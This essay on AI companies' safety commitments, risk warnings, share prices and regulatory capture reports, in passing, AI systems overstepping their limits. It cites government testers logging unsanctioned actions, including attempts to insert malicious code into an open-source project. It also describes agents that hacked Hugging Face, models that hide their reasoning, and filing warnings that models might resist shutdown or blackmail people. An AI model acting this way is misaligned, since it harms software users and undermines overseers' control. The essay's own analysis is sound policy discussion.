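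A low correlation with capability doesn't show that a benchmark is useful, and the correlations may change as models change. Ren and colleagues suggest that some tests of robustness to misleading inputs measured something distinct from capability in earlier models but now mostly track it. The negative correlations are a reason not to rely on greater capability to make models safer, since the stronger models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The researchers recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

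### The promise to pause

One argument is that careful developers should lead because others will build AI anyway. This holds only if rivals are so close behind that stopping would achieve little, the careful developer stays careful under competitive pressure, and its progress doesn't speed up rivals enough to cancel the benefit.

Outsiders can use a written safety policy to check whether a company is staying careful. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to help make biological weapons, for example. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* (2026) quotes Anthropic's original statement that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind.

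Williams and Freund (2026) explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, that the first policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. The company says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do, but many stronger measures are now recommendations for the whole industry. If it has a clear lead, it still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained or it no longer believes it has that lead. It also promises a delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards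 that it has not matched. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. The company also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. According to its changelog, it had revised the policy four more times by July 2026.

The company's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone.

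Holden Karnofsky, who once sat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy, led the revision. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he writes that protecting Anthropic's models from state-backed hackers in time could have meant pausing for years. He also thinks that pausing before the company had convincing evidence of danger would look like raising a false alarm. He disclosed in *We're not ready* that he was married to Anthropic's president, which gives him an interest in the company's success.

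Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), credits Anthropic with openly admitting that it changed the policy but says it broke promises people had relied on. He writes that many people who feared AI had treated the policy as a compromise, accepting further development because it set a condition that would stop it. Habryka, whom he quotes, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them, and thinks this gave them "social license to work at Anthropic". But Habryka also considers the old policy unworkable and thinks the company was right to abandon it.

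Karnofsky replies that a voluntary pause was never a core goal of such policies, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to one. But advocates did cite a possible pause as a reason to support the policy. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, an early defence, praised it partly for making a pause more likely if the company could not put protections in place quickly enough.

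These recollections are good evidence that the promise made some people more comfortable with Anthropic. They don't show how many engineers would otherwise have refused to work there, or how much more slowly the company would have advanced without those engineers. The policy also had benefits that count against the charge. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to misuse for chemical and biological weapons, and Williams and Freund report that 11 other companies adopted similar frameworks.

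Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. If they are right, dropping its promise to pause may have changed the company's speed very little, but the promise had earned it goodwill for restraint it would not have exercised. They came to see the revision more favourably because they would rather a company be honest about such limits than make promises it won't keep. They also say that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

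### Could safety measures make a later failure worse?

Even safety work that prevents accidents might do harm if it allows developers to build more powerful systems before something goes wrong. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, illustrate this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so giving it to her turns a few broken bones into a likely death. Their argument about AI has four premises:

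1. A safety failure will occur. They suggest defining this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The philosophers offer this as a puzzle about which premise to reject. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising doesn't make the instruments more dangerous over time.

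The first premise is stronger than the claim that AI will always carry some risk. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding failure for a century is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and it approaches zero over longer periods. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and halves each year, the chance of a failure ever happening is about 2 per cent. Failure is therefore inevitable only if the risk stops falling or falls too slowly.

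Cappelen and colleagues expect the risk of failure to fall too slowly. Safety measures can only be as reliable as the fallible people and equipment they depend on. Near-perfect safety also requires precise control, while a powerful system can do enormous damage by acting at random. Using AI to improve safety may not solve this, because AI's capacity for harm might temporarily grow faster than its ability to prevent it. These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but they make failure certain only if people keep running such systems indefinitely. People might decide not to build them, a reply that Cappelen and colleagues leave for further work.

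Their argument can survive without certainty, however. Suppose that an AI system without a safety measure is sure to fail and cause harm D₀. With the measure, it has only a chance *q* of failing, but the harm would be D₁. The measure reduces expected harm if

*q* × D₁ < D₀.

If the later failure would be ten times as bad, *q* must be below 10 per cent. If the early failure would kill 10,000 people and the later one would kill all 8 billion, *q* must be below about one in 800,000. This calculation leaves out the benefits of AI, but it shows why a safety measure that prevents most failures might not be good enough.

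The calculation also assumes that the early failure replaces the later one. If developers repair the system and continue, the world may suffer both. Cappelen and colleagues consider a terrorist who plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city. If the village is saved, the first successful attack is the larger one on the town, but saving the village still saves lives if the town and city will be attacked anyway. They reply that later AI disasters are not certain, and that preventing small accidents could make a large one happen sooner by making AI look safe and attracting more funding. That is possible, but they give no evidence of how much funding it would attract.

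Another reply is that people could limit the damage when AI fails. The philosophers doubt that such measures can keep up with increasingly powerful systems, and warn that they might also delay a failure until it is more harmful. But they concede that the measures could be worth providing even if they help AI become more capable, just as handles fixed to the rock could help the climber get higher but also give her something to grab as she fell.

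The argument therefore has to be applied to each safety measure separately. It applies to RLHF to the extent that RLHF makes models more useful and helps fund stronger ones. A promise to pause would have the opposite effect if a company kept it, because development would stop before failures became more dangerous.

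## Do warnings of catastrophe bring AI companies money?

Ng argues that warnings attract investment because people take "dangerous" to mean "powerful". For this to work, investors have to believe the warnings about how capable AI is but discount the danger. An investor who believed both would expect lawsuits, strict regulation or a forced shutdown, and would pay less for the shares. But people may well be selective in what they believe. Someone who finds extinction too outlandish to take literally may treat the warning only as a boast about the product.

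### Why danger might sell

Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues that people who think AI could wipe out civilisation will assume it "can surely handle some work emails". He thinks companies need a story this grand because they are spending enormous sums on a technology whose profits are still speculative.

Warnings might also make executives seem honest. In The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson cites research going back to the 1940s which found that admitting an argument's weaknesses makes it more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical audiences. An executive who warns that his product could go badly wrong may therefore be more convincing when he praises it. Olson says the strategy has "worked brilliantly", but she gives no figures for sales or investment.

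In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack found that warning labels increased people's interest in violent television programmes. This finding applies only partly to AI. A viewer risks very little by watching a violent film, but an investor can lose a lot of money if a company's product proves as dangerous as its makers say. Viewers who like violence also learn from the label that the programme contains what they want, whereas a warning about extinction gives a law firm very little evidence about whether a model can check contracts. The experiment is therefore better evidence that warnings bring AI companies attention than that they bring them money.

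Critics also point to timing. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks around the start of June 2026 in which both companies published warnings that AI was outpacing regulation, released their most powerful models so far and filed confidential paperwork to sell shares. The timing looks bad, but companies that publish so much will often do several of these things at once.

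There is better evidence that investors respond to what they believe AI can do. Axios' *We've been warned* (April 2026) reported that software companies had lost $2 trillion in value that year as investors realised, week by week, which human tasks the latest models could perform. By this account, investors were reacting to the models' abilities, which they could have learned about without hearing anything about extinction.

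The subject of a warning also matters. Olson observes that by 2026 executives had largely moved from warning about extinction to warning about jobs and cyberattacks. That January, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. An employer might hear this as a promise of lower wage bills, so it could help sell AI. Extinction offers customers no such benefit, so evidence that warnings about jobs attract money would not show that warnings about extinction do.

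### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Withholding a model is a more dramatic warning than an essay or interview. In 2019 OpenAI announced that GPT-2, an early text generator, was too dangerous to release in full, mainly because people might use it to mass-produce misleading text. The company released the full model later that year. Olson writes that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

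In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, but gave access only to companies it had vetted, including Apple and Amazon. The model had found zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in several operating systems. Anthropic started Project Glasswing to help technology companies repair such flaws before models like Mythos became widely available.

Both announcements brought their companies publicity, but the evidence of danger differed. OpenAI was predicting how people might misuse GPT-2, while Mythos had already found flaws that software makers could check. Olson found the Mythos results unsettling, though she thought it hard for outsiders to tell how far Anthropic was exaggerating. Government testers later supplied some independent evidence about a successor, Mythos 5. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026)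 reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models, including attempts to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Mythos 5 took most of the 19 actions.

According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos "clearly incredible marketing" and compared the company to someone who has built a bomb and says "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". He also said that some people use safety to justify keeping AI in a few hands, and that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

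OpenAI had a competing product to promote when Altman made his remarks. It had launched its own highly capable cybersecurity model the week before, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise*. Within months, Altman told staff that OpenAI would first offer GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos, according to The Information. In September, OpenAI announced that only trusted testers would initially get the strongest cyber abilities of its next model, Astra, Axios reported in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

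OpenAI may have copied a marketing trick that worked, or it may have concluded that such models need restrictions. Politics may also have influenced the decision, since The Information described limited releases as the new normal after a showdown between the Trump administration and Anthropic. Altman's change of practice makes it harder to treat a restricted release as proof of a marketing motive.

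The financial effect is also unclear. A company that restricts a model gives up sales to everyone it turns away, at least for a while. It may recover some of that revenue by charging approved customers more or by attracting buyers to its other models. Checking whether this happened with Mythos would require Anthropic's sales before and after the announcement, and an estimate of what it would have earned from an ordinary launch.

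### Executives, the public and customers

Most heads of the largest technology companies played down the risk of extinction from AI, though they would have had reason to warn of it if such talk were good for business. At the end of 2024, nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, but Musk was the only current head of a technology giant who had said outright that AI might end humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had said it was overhyped. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, compared AI to a microwave oven and said he had never worried about it. Nvidia's value rose from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in the two years after ChatGPT appeared, so Huang's lack of alarm didn't put investors off.

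Zuckerberg seems to have thought that warnings would hurt his business. The journalist Cade Metz reports in his book *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg met Musk in 2014 and urged him to tone down his warnings about AI, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Altman and Amodei also became more optimistic in public as their companies grew. Altman said in late 2023 that he didn't think humanity would go extinct, and his 2024 essay on the coming "intelligence age" did not mention extinction. A month later Amodei published a long essay on how well things could go, partly because he disliked his reputation as a doomer. If they had thought warnings of catastrophe were bringing in investors, they probably wouldn't have softened them.

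This evidence has two weaknesses. First, the giants already had profits and customers, but a start-up has to persuade investors that it might build something extraordinary. Altman could have benefited from frightening talk in 2015 and dropped it once he had revenue to show investors. Second, executives have changed their tone since 2024. Satya Nadella of Microsoft, who once said he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AGI, was among those who supported Amodei's call to slow down in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*. By then Altman was calling the risk of extinction "unacceptable".

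Serazio calls AI deeply unpopular with the public, citing a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey. Axios reported in April that resentment was building fast and that Altman's home had been attacked twice in one week. Altman wrote afterwards that "The fear and anxiety about AI is justified". Unpopularity can lose companies customers and make it easier for politicians to restrict them. But people may dislike AI mostly because of jobs or fake images rather than warnings, and fund managers can still buy shares in an unpopular company. The public mood is evidence that warnings could hurt AI companies, but it does not show how much they have.

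Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's claim that businesses prefer models they can easily control and understand, so building safe AI is also good business. On this view, customers pay Anthropic for safety, but warnings might still help by making safety seem worth paying for, as Altman's joke about the bomb shelter implies. Warnings would help in this way only if customers feared AI in general but trusted Anthropic's models.

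At least some of Anthropic's customers seem to have found its caution a nuisance. According to Axios, the company updated its Fable and Mythos models in September 2026 in response to criticism of their cost, their data sharing and their readiness to refuse requests. The industry's paid advertising doesn't rely on fear. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The ads he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters, which suggests that companies don't consider fear their best sales pitch. Investors may respond differently from television viewers, but the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that warnings had caused investment.

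An experiment could test whether warnings of catastrophe raise what investors will pay for an AI company. Researchers could show professional investors the same company accounts, add a warning about extinction for a randomly chosen half of the investors, and ask everyone what they would pay for the company. A second version could replace the warning with a plain description of the model's abilities. If both additions raised the price by the same amount, investors would be paying for the abilities, and the warning would add nothing.

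### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must describe its risks in a prospectus. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates share offerings. The draft circulated among investors and reporters in late September, and Anthropic filed a public version on 26 October.

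Anthropic's prospectus warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the risks fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include the possibility that models resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI company, used 38 pages for its risks when it listed in June.

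Before the draft leaked, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) had called the possible end of civilisation "a doozy of a risk factor". Some commentators on the filings also saw the risks as a reason for doubt. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), the analyst Trevor Noren said that misbehaving models made AI companies' continued growth less certain, and that ordinary investors had "every reason to question that path". Noren treated the warning as a business problem, but warnings can bring in money the way critics describe only if investors see them as a sign of strength.

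The length of the list is weak evidence of whether Anthropic thinks danger attracts investors. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. They have a legal reason to, because investors who lose money can sue over risks a company left out. The State of AI argues that Anthropic could discuss existential risk with unusually few consequences until it had to put its views in a document that its officers and directors would sign. But the same legal pressure would lead a company to mention a remote danger it didn't really believe in.

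The tone of the filing may be more revealing. After a close reading, Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the document mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and is written to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. If Anthropic's leaders thought that fear of extinction raised the share price, we would expect them to use it in a document written for investors. Instead, they made direct claims about AI's power, arguing in the draft that it could reshape the economy more profoundly than electricity or the internet had, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

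The founders also presented their company as part of the solution. Their letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, describes Anthropic as founded largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Elsewhere, the filing warns that a serious accident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. These passages are much more consistent with Amodei's view that safety sells than with the theory that danger does.

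The 93 pages of warnings did not prevent a successful sale. WGCU reported that Anthropic had aimed for $70 to $78 a share but sold 956 million shares at $83, and that the price reached $97.17 by the end of the first day. The company's rapid growth may be enough to explain why investors bought despite the warnings.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it. A company that fears AI and one that only wants publicity can both call AI dangerous, so an outsider cannot tell from the words alone which company is sincere. A costly signal is an action that requires a sacrifice an insincere speaker would not make.

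A simple model shows when a pause in development would count as a costly signal. Let *G* be what a company gains by looking careful, *V* the value it places on avoiding the danger itself, and *c* the cost of the pause. A worried company will pause if *G* + *V* is greater than *c*. An unworried company will pause only if *G* alone is greater than *c*. The pause therefore separates them only when

*G* < *c* < *G* + *V*.

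Suppose two AI companies would each gain $100 million from looking careful, and one of them is also worried about the danger and values avoiding it at $300 million (these figures are invented). If a pause costs $200 million, only the worried company will pause. If it costs $50 million, both will, and outsiders can't tell from the pause what either company believes.

Between July and October 2026, AI companies and their staff took several steps to slow AI down or warn about it, some of which required much greater sacrifices than others. Signing the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July required one of the smallest. According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed it, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. They asked for tools that would make it possible to slow the automated development of AI, a smaller request than an immediate slowdown.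 Signing may have annoyed some managers, but an employer can't easily punish so many people.

Amodei took a larger risk on 12 September, when he published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months AI agents "could be capable of taking over the entire internet". Anthropic was preparing to go public, and The Paypers reports that its seven founders' combined stake was worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price. If the essay had lowered that price by 1 per cent, they would have lost about $1.5 billion on paper.

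But the essay committed Anthropic to less than its headline suggested. The company agreed to let outside evaluators work inside it. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does. An industry-wide slowdown might even be profitable. The investment strategist Billy Leung argued in *Anthropic's AI warning may weigh on chip stocks, but trade seen intact* (Burgess, Hsu and Yokoyama, 2026) that a slower pace would give companies more time to make money from what they had already built.

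Coxon resigned from Anthropic a few days before the essay appeared. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." The listing ten weeks later was expected to make thousands of current and former employees millionaires on paper, so leaving could have cost him a lot of money, depending on how many of his shares he was allowed to keep. His resignation is good evidence of what he believed, but it did the company little harm and doesn't show what its executives believed. Hubinger, who agreed with him but stayed, took a different risk by writing publicly that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

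OpenAI halted part of the training of its latest models for two weeks in August, after its agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and paused training more broadly in late September after another incident. Such pauses are costly because researchers and expensive computers may stand idle while rivals continue. Fortune noted that Anthropic had also taken steps to pause training, but that both companies were reportedly working on more powerful models at the same time.

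OpenAI probably gave up the most when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had done badly in safety tests, shortly before its planned October release. The Paypers reports that OpenAI had told investors its growth sped up after it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that it expected annualised revenue to rise from $50 billion to $70 billion by the end of the year. Delaying the next model could therefore be expensive, though less so if an improved version follows quickly. Altman also gave up a share offering in 2026, citing safety, but OpenAI could still raise money privately.

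These decisions are hard to explain as advertising, but they do not prove that OpenAI feared extinction. A company without that fear might stop training to avoid another break-in and the lawsuits that could follow, or shelve an unreliable model because customers would complain. In the model above, *V* includes those ordinary dangers too.

The company with the most alarming reputation was not always the first to slow a release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra, while Anthropic maintained that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Anthropic also said that safety work took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research during a sample week in July. That computing power costs money, but some of the safety work probably also makes Claude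 easier to sell.

### Testing the claim with share prices

An event study compares what a share price did after some news with what it would probably have done anyway. Researchers first use past prices to estimate how the share usually moves with the market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

Here β (beta) measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α (alpha) is the share's average return when the market does not move. Suppose a developer's share has an α of 0 and a β of 1.5, and rises 1.2 per cent on the day the developer's chief executive warns of catastrophe. If the market rose 0.8 per cent that day, the share's expected return was 1.5 × 0.8, or 1.2 per cent. The abnormal return is zero, so the share gained nothing from the warning even though it went up.

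Share price moves on the first trading day after Amodei's essay are hard to attribute to the essay alone. On 14 September an index of chip companies fell 6 per cent in early trading, compared with 1.7 per cent for the Nasdaq 100, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm*. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell by as much as 13.2 per cent. But Anthropic and OpenAI were still private, so neither had a public share price. Altman had also just ruled out an OpenAI listing that year, which gave SoftBank's shareholders a separate reason to sell. Mint's *US market crash* adds that traders expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

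Amodei had also combined his warning with a proposal to slow down, and investors seem to have reacted to the proposal. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Nvidia's shares fell by more than 3 per cent while those of Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose, as investors separated companies that need endless spending on AI from those that could profit by cutting it. That makes sense if investors expected the big technology companies to buy fewer chips, but it provides little evidence about whether frightening talk makes a developer seem more valuable. On the same day there were reports that Nvidia might invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so it apparently remained interested in the company despite the fall in its shares.

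Anthropic's listing allowed a more direct test. On 24 November, before the New York markets opened, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who thought AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that they feared models were hiding their reasoning, and that some wanted training to stop altogether. Anthropic replied that it might slow or hold back releases even when that was costly.

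Anthropic's shares fell 6.5 per cent that day and the Nasdaq fell 1.5 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. With an assumed α of 0 and β of 1.5, the expected return was −2.25 per cent and the abnormal return was

−6.5 − (−2.25) = −4.25 percentage points.

This is weak evidence that the report of employees' fears hurt Anthropic, because the shares had traded for only four days and the β is therefore a guess. The previous day's result shows how unreliable the method is with so little data. On 23 November Anthropic fell 1.4 per cent while a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 rose 7 per cent, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock Drops Further Despite Tech Rally*. The same assumptions give an abnormal return of −11.9 points for that day, which is almost three times as large. The main news that day was Huang's return as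 chief executive of Nvidia after a brief absence. One analyst said he would sell his Anthropic shares because Huang would promote free, downloadable models that compete with Claude.

That concern could also explain part of the next day's fall. The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing* mentions share sales by insiders and a valuation of about 40 times annual revenue as further reasons for investors to worry. One day's price is not enough to separate the effect of the employees' warning from the effects of these other concerns.

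A useful study would need at least several months of prices and a list of warnings drawn up before the researchers looked at the returns. It would have to leave out days when the company also released a model or announced earnings. If Anthropic's abnormal returns usually vary by about 4 percentage points a day, one warning would have to move the price by roughly 8 points to stand out. With 25 warnings, an average effect of 1.6 points would be enough, because averaging reduces the noise.

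Even a study like this could miss a real effect. Investors have heard Amodei's fears for years, so the share price may already reflect them, in which case another essay would not move it. The study also could not measure how warnings affected Anthropic between 2021 and 2026, when the company was raising its first $141 billion and had no public share price.

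## Do AI companies gain from the regulation that their warnings invite?

Lawmakers, like investors, hear warnings about AI. If lawmakers respond with rules that hurt an AI company's competitors more than the company itself, the company could profit. Economists described this possibility in other industries long before anyone applied it to AI.

### How a company can profit from rules that bind it

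In the classic account of regulatory capture, George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually get the regulation they want. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth millions of dollars a year to each established company but cost each customer only a few dollars, so the companies have much more reason to lobby over it. Later theorists also count cases in which an industry weakens or prevents rules. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "capture" only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public, so lobbying for a good law does not count.

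Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can even profit from a rule that raises its own costs, so long as the rule does enough damage to its rivals. If rivals have to charge more or leave the market, the company can raise its own price. When its sales stay the same,

change in profit = (rise in price − rise in its own cost per unit) × units sold.

Suppose a company sells a million subscriptions, and a new rule adds $1 to the cost of each. The company can truthfully call the rule a burden. But if the rule also makes things hard enough for its rivals that it can charge $3 more per subscription, it gains $2 million overall.

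The economist Bruce Yandle explained, also in 1983, how such rules win political support. His example was the laws in parts of the United States that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers benefited because drinkers had nowhere else to buy alcohol. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the two groups did not have to cooperate. The investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI in 2023, with people who fear AI as the Baptists and executives who want protection from competition as the bootleggers. Since the Baptists in this comparison are sincere, campaigners can't answer him by proving that they are sincere.

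A rule's effect on competition depends heavily on which companies it covers. Suppose every AI developer has to spend $2 million a year on audits and paperwork. That is 10 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $20 million and 0.004 per cent for one with $50 billion, so the burden is 2,500 times as heavy for the small company. If lawmakers exempt companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing and the large one still pays $2 million. The exemption gives the small company the advantage, though $2 million is too little to slow the large one down. A company that grows past the threshold would start by paying 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

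Revenue thresholds don't remove every worry. Some rules apply to any model trained with enough computing power, which could include one from a well-funded startup with little revenue. A rule that holds developers responsible for how other people use their models would be especially hard on those who let anyone download and modify them, because they can't withdraw a model once people have copied it.

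### The accusation and Altman's licences

Ng had already made the charge that large developers want regulation to hold back open rivals before October 2026, in a letter to readers of The Batch titled *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He also argued in the letter that fear helps people who sell compliance services, and alleged that a prominent backer of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, had this conflict of interest. He was apparently referring to Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill and who had co-founded a company that tests AI models. Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company while the legislature was debating the bill. Ng added that individual motives are hard to guess and that he prefers to argue about what a policy would do.

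In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Hassabis of attempting regulatory capture. The Conversation reported that he thought AI models would become public infrastructure and should therefore be open. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote in October 2025 that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups.

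The accusers had interests of their own, though that doesn't make their accusations false. Meta was giving its models away when LeCun made his accusation, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some talk of regulatory capture, because companies that accuse others of seeking regulation often want to avoid it themselves.

The critics' main evidence is Altman's proposal to a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license developers of the most capable models. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the AI company Stability AI, said that licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a protection against competitors. The timing encouraged suspicion because a memo purportedly leaked from Google that spring, which The Conversation mentions, argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that open models would catch up with them.

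Altman's proposal was narrower than the accusation suggests. He told the senators that new laws should not hold back small companies, researchers or open models working at a smaller scale, and OpenAI wrote later that month that models below a high threshold of capability should need no licence or audit. Licences could still have protected OpenAI, because a start-up would have needed the government's permission once its models could compete with OpenAI's best.

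OpenAI did little to pursue the idea afterwards. *Time* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the EU's AI Act. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before companies released powerful AI would be "disastrous". If the licences were a plan to shut out competitors, he seems to have abandoned it within two years. Or he may never have expected Congress to adopt the proposal, and valued it for making OpenAI look responsible.

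### How companies responded to actual bills

State legislatures gave developers several chances to support or oppose real rules.

| Bill | Developers or auditors covered | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train | Safety plans, a means of shutting models down, yearly audits and liability for severe harm | Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
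| SB 53, California | Developers of the most powerful models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety frameworks, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers | Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Large developers, with a $500 million revenue threshold in the final version | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
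| SB 315, Illinois | Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Yearly independent audits | Governor Pritzker signed it in July 2026 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, California | Organisations that assess or audit AI | Criteria for approving assessors, and a register of auditors by 2029 | Newsom signed both in September 2026 |

SB 1047 was the strictest of these, and most large developers opposed it, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it too. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made some of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill although he owned an AI company. Wilson Sonsini's *Governor Newsom Signs (and Vetoes) Major California AI Legislation* called the veto a big win for the many industry members, politicians and academics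 who had lobbied against the bill. Newsom objected that the bill focused on large models although small ones could pose similar risks.

His objection fits poorly with the claim that safety bills protect the largest companies from small ones. SB 1047 burdened the large companies, and a start-up without $100 million to spend on training had no direct duties under it. Critics such as Ng and LeCun argued that it would still hurt small developers, because Meta and others might stop releasing the open models that these developers build on. This harm would have been real, but it does not explain why OpenAI and Google also opposed the bill, since they would have gained from less competition from open models.

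Companies were friendlier to the milder SB 53. Anthropic endorsed it shortly before the legislature's final vote. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* quoted a Meta spokesperson who called it "a positive step". OpenAI did not openly oppose it, but asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules instead. CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI transparency law* reported that the trade group Chamber of Progress remained critical and wanted standards based on measurable harm that would not penalise innovators.

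New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The legislature passed a stricter version in June 2025, Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support. The survey *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025) concluded that every leading American developer opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state AI laws even without an adequate federal replacement.

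OpenAI had moved closer to Anthropic's position by September 2026. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 813 and AB 1405 in August, and OpenAI followed hours before Newsom signed them, according to Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California*. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills, expecting them to add to a patchwork of conflicting rules, Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported. SB 813 was easy for developers to support because it does not itself require them to hire an auditor, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026) points out. The Illinois law requires an outside audit every year, StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports, but it leaves out the small companies that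 an expensive audit would hurt most.

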